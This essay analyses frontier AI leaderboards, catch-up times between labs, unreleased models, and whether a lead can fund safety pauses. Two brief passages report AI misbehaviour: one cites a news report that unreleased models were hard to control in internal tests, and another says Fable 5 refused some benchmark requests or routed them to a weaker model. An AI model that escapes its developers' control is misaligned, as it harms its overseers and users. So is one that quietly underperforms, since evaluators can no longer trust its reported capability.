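| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
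| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge without made-up answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |

Six models from five companies each came first on at least one of the nine tests. Opus 5.5 won only three, but those three carry 40% of the weight.

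Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall, and different weights could have reversed the order. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by four percentage points on FrontierCode and lost to it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap would have moved 1.2 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour, enough to put OpenAI first on the rounded scores. A physicist and a programmer could reasonably disagree about the right weights.

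A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to work. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting, which cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost $0.98. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36 at maximum effort.

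## How far ahead the leader is, with and without unreleased models

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.71 on the ECI. That was 5.8 points above the best model from any other company that day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.93. As a rough guide, Epoch AI found when it launched the index that a five-point gain went with about a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete.

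It is harder to say how far ahead OpenAI was in time. These are three reasonable answers:

| Measure | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|
| Margin divided by the usual rate of progress | About 5 months |
| Time since OpenAI first reached Opus 4.7's level | 77 days |
| Time until a rival matched GPT-5.5 Pro (*catch-up time*) | 47 days |

At the usual rate, Epoch AI's 14 points a year, the 5.78-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.7 equals 0.41 years, or about five months. Epoch's trend line reaches Opus 4.7's score in early January, more than three months before Anthropic released the model, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score in early June, about six weeks after OpenAI released it.

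OpenAI first beat Opus 4.7's score on 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.22. OpenAI then gained another 5.5 points in 77 days, a rate of about 26 points a year. The lead is shorter when measured by looking back than when estimated from the trend, because OpenAI had been improving at nearly twice the usual rate.

Anthropic then moved even faster. Its Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro only 12 days later. Companies improve in jumps, so a yearly average is a poor guide to when the next jump will come. The margin still shows the size of a lead on the day a model comes out. A competitor would most like to know the catch-up time, but nobody can measure it until the lead is over.

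### How uncertain these figures are

All three figures have wide error bars. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the 90% range for OpenAI's margin is roughly 2.5 to 9.4 points, or two to eight months. This range is probably a little too wide, since Epoch fits all the scores together and some errors will move both scores in the same direction.

OpenAI's 77-day lead is less certain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex contains all of Opus 4.7's, so it isn't clear which model is better. In Epoch AI's July scores, Opus 4.7 scored 0.46 points higher than Codex. On those scores, OpenAI didn't reach Opus 4.7's level until GPT-5.4 Pro in March, which reduces its lead from 77 days to 49. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 0.9 points higher in September, the lead would have been 133 days.

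The catch-up time depends on whether Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro, and Epoch has reversed their order twice. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in the July scores, and Fable 5 was ahead again in September.

### Catch-up times since GPT-4

A model's catch-up time ends only when a rival company matches it, even if its own company has already replaced it at the top. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro led for 49 days before OpenAI replaced it, but no rival matched it for 96 days.

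These catch-up times come from Epoch's September scores and release dates, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro again counts from 25 March 2025 instead of Epoch's 31 March:

| Leading model | Days until a rival matched it | First rival to do so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| GPT-4o | 38 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
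| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | o1-mini |
| o1-mini | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| o1 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | o3 |
| o3 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| o3-pro | 161 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 | 103 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 Pro | 42 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 126 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 112 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 96 | Claude Fable 5 |
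| GPT-5.5 Pro | 47 | Claude Fable 5 |

After GPT-4, the median catch-up time is 90 days, nearly twice the median time in first place. The median catch-up time rose from 78 days for the first eight models after GPT-4 to about 100 for the next eight, so there is no sign that rivals are catching up faster.

OpenAI has been harder to catch than its competitors. Rivals took a median of about 100 days to match its leading models after GPT-4, while OpenAI matched each of the Anthropic and Google models in the table within 84 days. Claude Fable 5 isn't in the table because no rival had matched it in the September scores. No Chinese company has led the ECI, but DeepSeek appears in the table because its R1 beat o1-mini in January 2025, after OpenAI had moved on to o1.

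Individual catch-up times can change a lot depending on which month's scores are used. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.09 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in the September scores but ahead in the July scores. Using the July scores would cut the time to catch GPT-5.2 Pro from 126 days to 56. xAI's Grok 4 also tied o3 in the July scores, which would cut the time to catch o3 from 216 days to 84. Even with changes like these, the median stays above two months.

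### From GPT-4 to Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, GPT-4 led it by 6.7 points, slightly more than GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Opus 4.7 almost three years later. But the best score was rising by only 6 points a year in 2023, so GPT-4's lead equaled about 13 months of progress. Progress was faster by the time of GPT-5.5 Pro, whose lead equaled about five months. At that rate, GPT-4's lead would have equaled less than six months.

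Leads measured this way have shrunk mostly because progress got faster, and only a little because margins got smaller. The 13 months shouldn't be taken too literally, because Claude Instant reduced GPT-4's margin to 5.1 points within a month, and Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 less than eight months after Claude 2 came out.

The same conversion makes Anthropic's lead in November 2026 look large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is a little over four months, or about three and a half to five months allowing for rounding.

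The score was also unusually high for its date. Extending Epoch's September trend line to that week gives about 168, with a 90% prediction range up to about 174. Bogaart and colleagues noted that this was only one data point.

Then OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reported that by 17 November it was roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI had made up four months' worth of progress in eight days or less.

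OpenAI could not have done four months of work in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The size of Anthropic's lead therefore depended largely on which company happened to release its model first.

Measuring the lead from when Anthropic first reached GPT-6 Astra's level gives another answer. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 169 and came out about six weeks before Fable 5.2, which suggests a lead of about six weeks. But Epoch estimated a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Opus 5.5. If it was, Anthropic first passed GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.2, and its lead by this measure was zero on the day Fable 5.2 was released.

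Epoch could give that probability because it had just changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and allows direct comparisons between two of them. Epoch was 99% sure that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower at 166, so a gap of that size is fairly conclusive.

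The new method's results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The S-shaped curve behind the index never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. This is a weakness at the top end of the index, because the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

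### A bigger lead on paid work?

The Remote Labor Index seems to show a much larger lead for Fable 5.2. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In the results Anthropic published at launch, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singled this out as a large and important gain, but noted that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 on some other tests.

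But a score can double without the lead being any bigger than the ECI shows. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of five ECI points should take a model from 21% to about 43%, which is almost exactly what happened on the Remote Labor Index. On one as shallow as WeirdML, the same gain would only take it to 28%. So if the Remote Labor Index is a steep benchmark, its result reflects the same lead as the ECI but looks more striking. In practical terms, the result also means that Fable 5.2 could do about twice as many of these jobs.

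OpenAI led on other tests of hard professional work by the end of the month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, so the difference is equivalent to about six tasks. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

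A company can even lead on one index while trailing on another. When GPT-6 Astra first took the lead on the ECI, it was two points above Fable 5.1, or nearly two months ahead at the usual rate. On Epoch's software engineering version of the index, Lee found Fable 5.1 ahead by three points, or about two and a half months.

### What the release dates leave out

Every lead so far is measured by release dates. Companies have their models before they release them, sometimes long before, and that delay can change who was ahead.

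OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The previous leader, OpenAI's o1, had come out on 17 December. Counting models from their announcement instead of their release would cut o1's time in first place from 98 days to three.

It would also erase Google's first lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 and scored lower than o3, so it took first place only because o3 wasn't available yet. Without that interruption, OpenAI would have led from September 2024 to November 2025, a run of 432 days and longer than GPT-4's. (This assumes that o3 was already as good in December as the version Epoch later scored.)

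Counting unreleased models can also reduce OpenAI's days in first place. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Mantell and Stewart gave Mythos Preview 165 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 162 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index. That doesn't prove Mythos Preview was better in general, and the September ECI scores don't include it.

Still, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it described the model as Mythos-class, with changes to make it safe for general use. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic overtook OpenAI's released models in April, which would shorten OpenAI's 180-day run to between 111 and 140 days. But this compares an unreleased Anthropic model with released OpenAI models. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 Pro before releasing it, and Epoch's data includes tests of a pre-release version.

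Restricted access is now a normal part of a launch. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line*, reported in September that OpenAI was limiting Astra's most advanced hacking ability to chosen partners. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* reports that in November Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later, a much shorter delay.

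Safeguards can also lower the scores of released models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5 passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and refused others. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. Outside evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public, so the published score for Fable 5 probably understates what Anthropic's best model could do.

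By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI may have had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios (2026) reported this in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, adding that the models had been hard to control in internal tests. Without scores for these models, we can't tell which company was ahead or by how much, so a tie between their public models is weak evidence that the companies were tied.

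### Can a company spend its lead on safety?

Leads also matter to people who worry about AI risk. They argue, roughly, that a company that pauses to make its models safer may lose first place to a less careful competitor. If it has a six-month lead, it can pause for up to six months and still be in front. So they think it is good for a careful company to be well ahead.

For this to work, the company has to know how long its lead is while it still has it. Fable 5.2 shows how hard that is. Someone who looked at the ECI on 11 November would have estimated that Anthropic had about four months to spare, but its public lead was gone six days later.

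Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research would continue.

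Six weeks of progress at the usual rate is 1.6 ECI points. Anthropic could easily have lost that much and stayed ahead when Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points. But by the time of the announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra had been roughly level with Fable 5.2 for at least 13 days, so Anthropic no longer had a clear public lead. Either company may have had a lead in unreleased models.

A company evidently doesn't need a measurable lead to slow down, at least for a few weeks. In a second example, from Linford's September report, OpenAI said it had slowed development of Astra while Anthropic was in first place. Both cases are evidence against the idea that only the leader can wait. We can't infer much from them about a six-month pause, which would set any of these companies back about seven points and leave it well behind if its rivals carried on.

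The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure may be so low because the delay affects only one company's large training run, while its smaller experiments and everyone else's work continue.

That estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its own next model safer, which is the more plausible benefit of a lead. A lead of a few months gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time unless other companies slow down too.

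Amodei announced two further measures that will make public leads a worse guide to how much time Anthropic has. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which at the usual rate sets it back by at most about half a point. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During that pause, a competitor could take first place on every public ranking even if Anthropic's best internal model is stronger.
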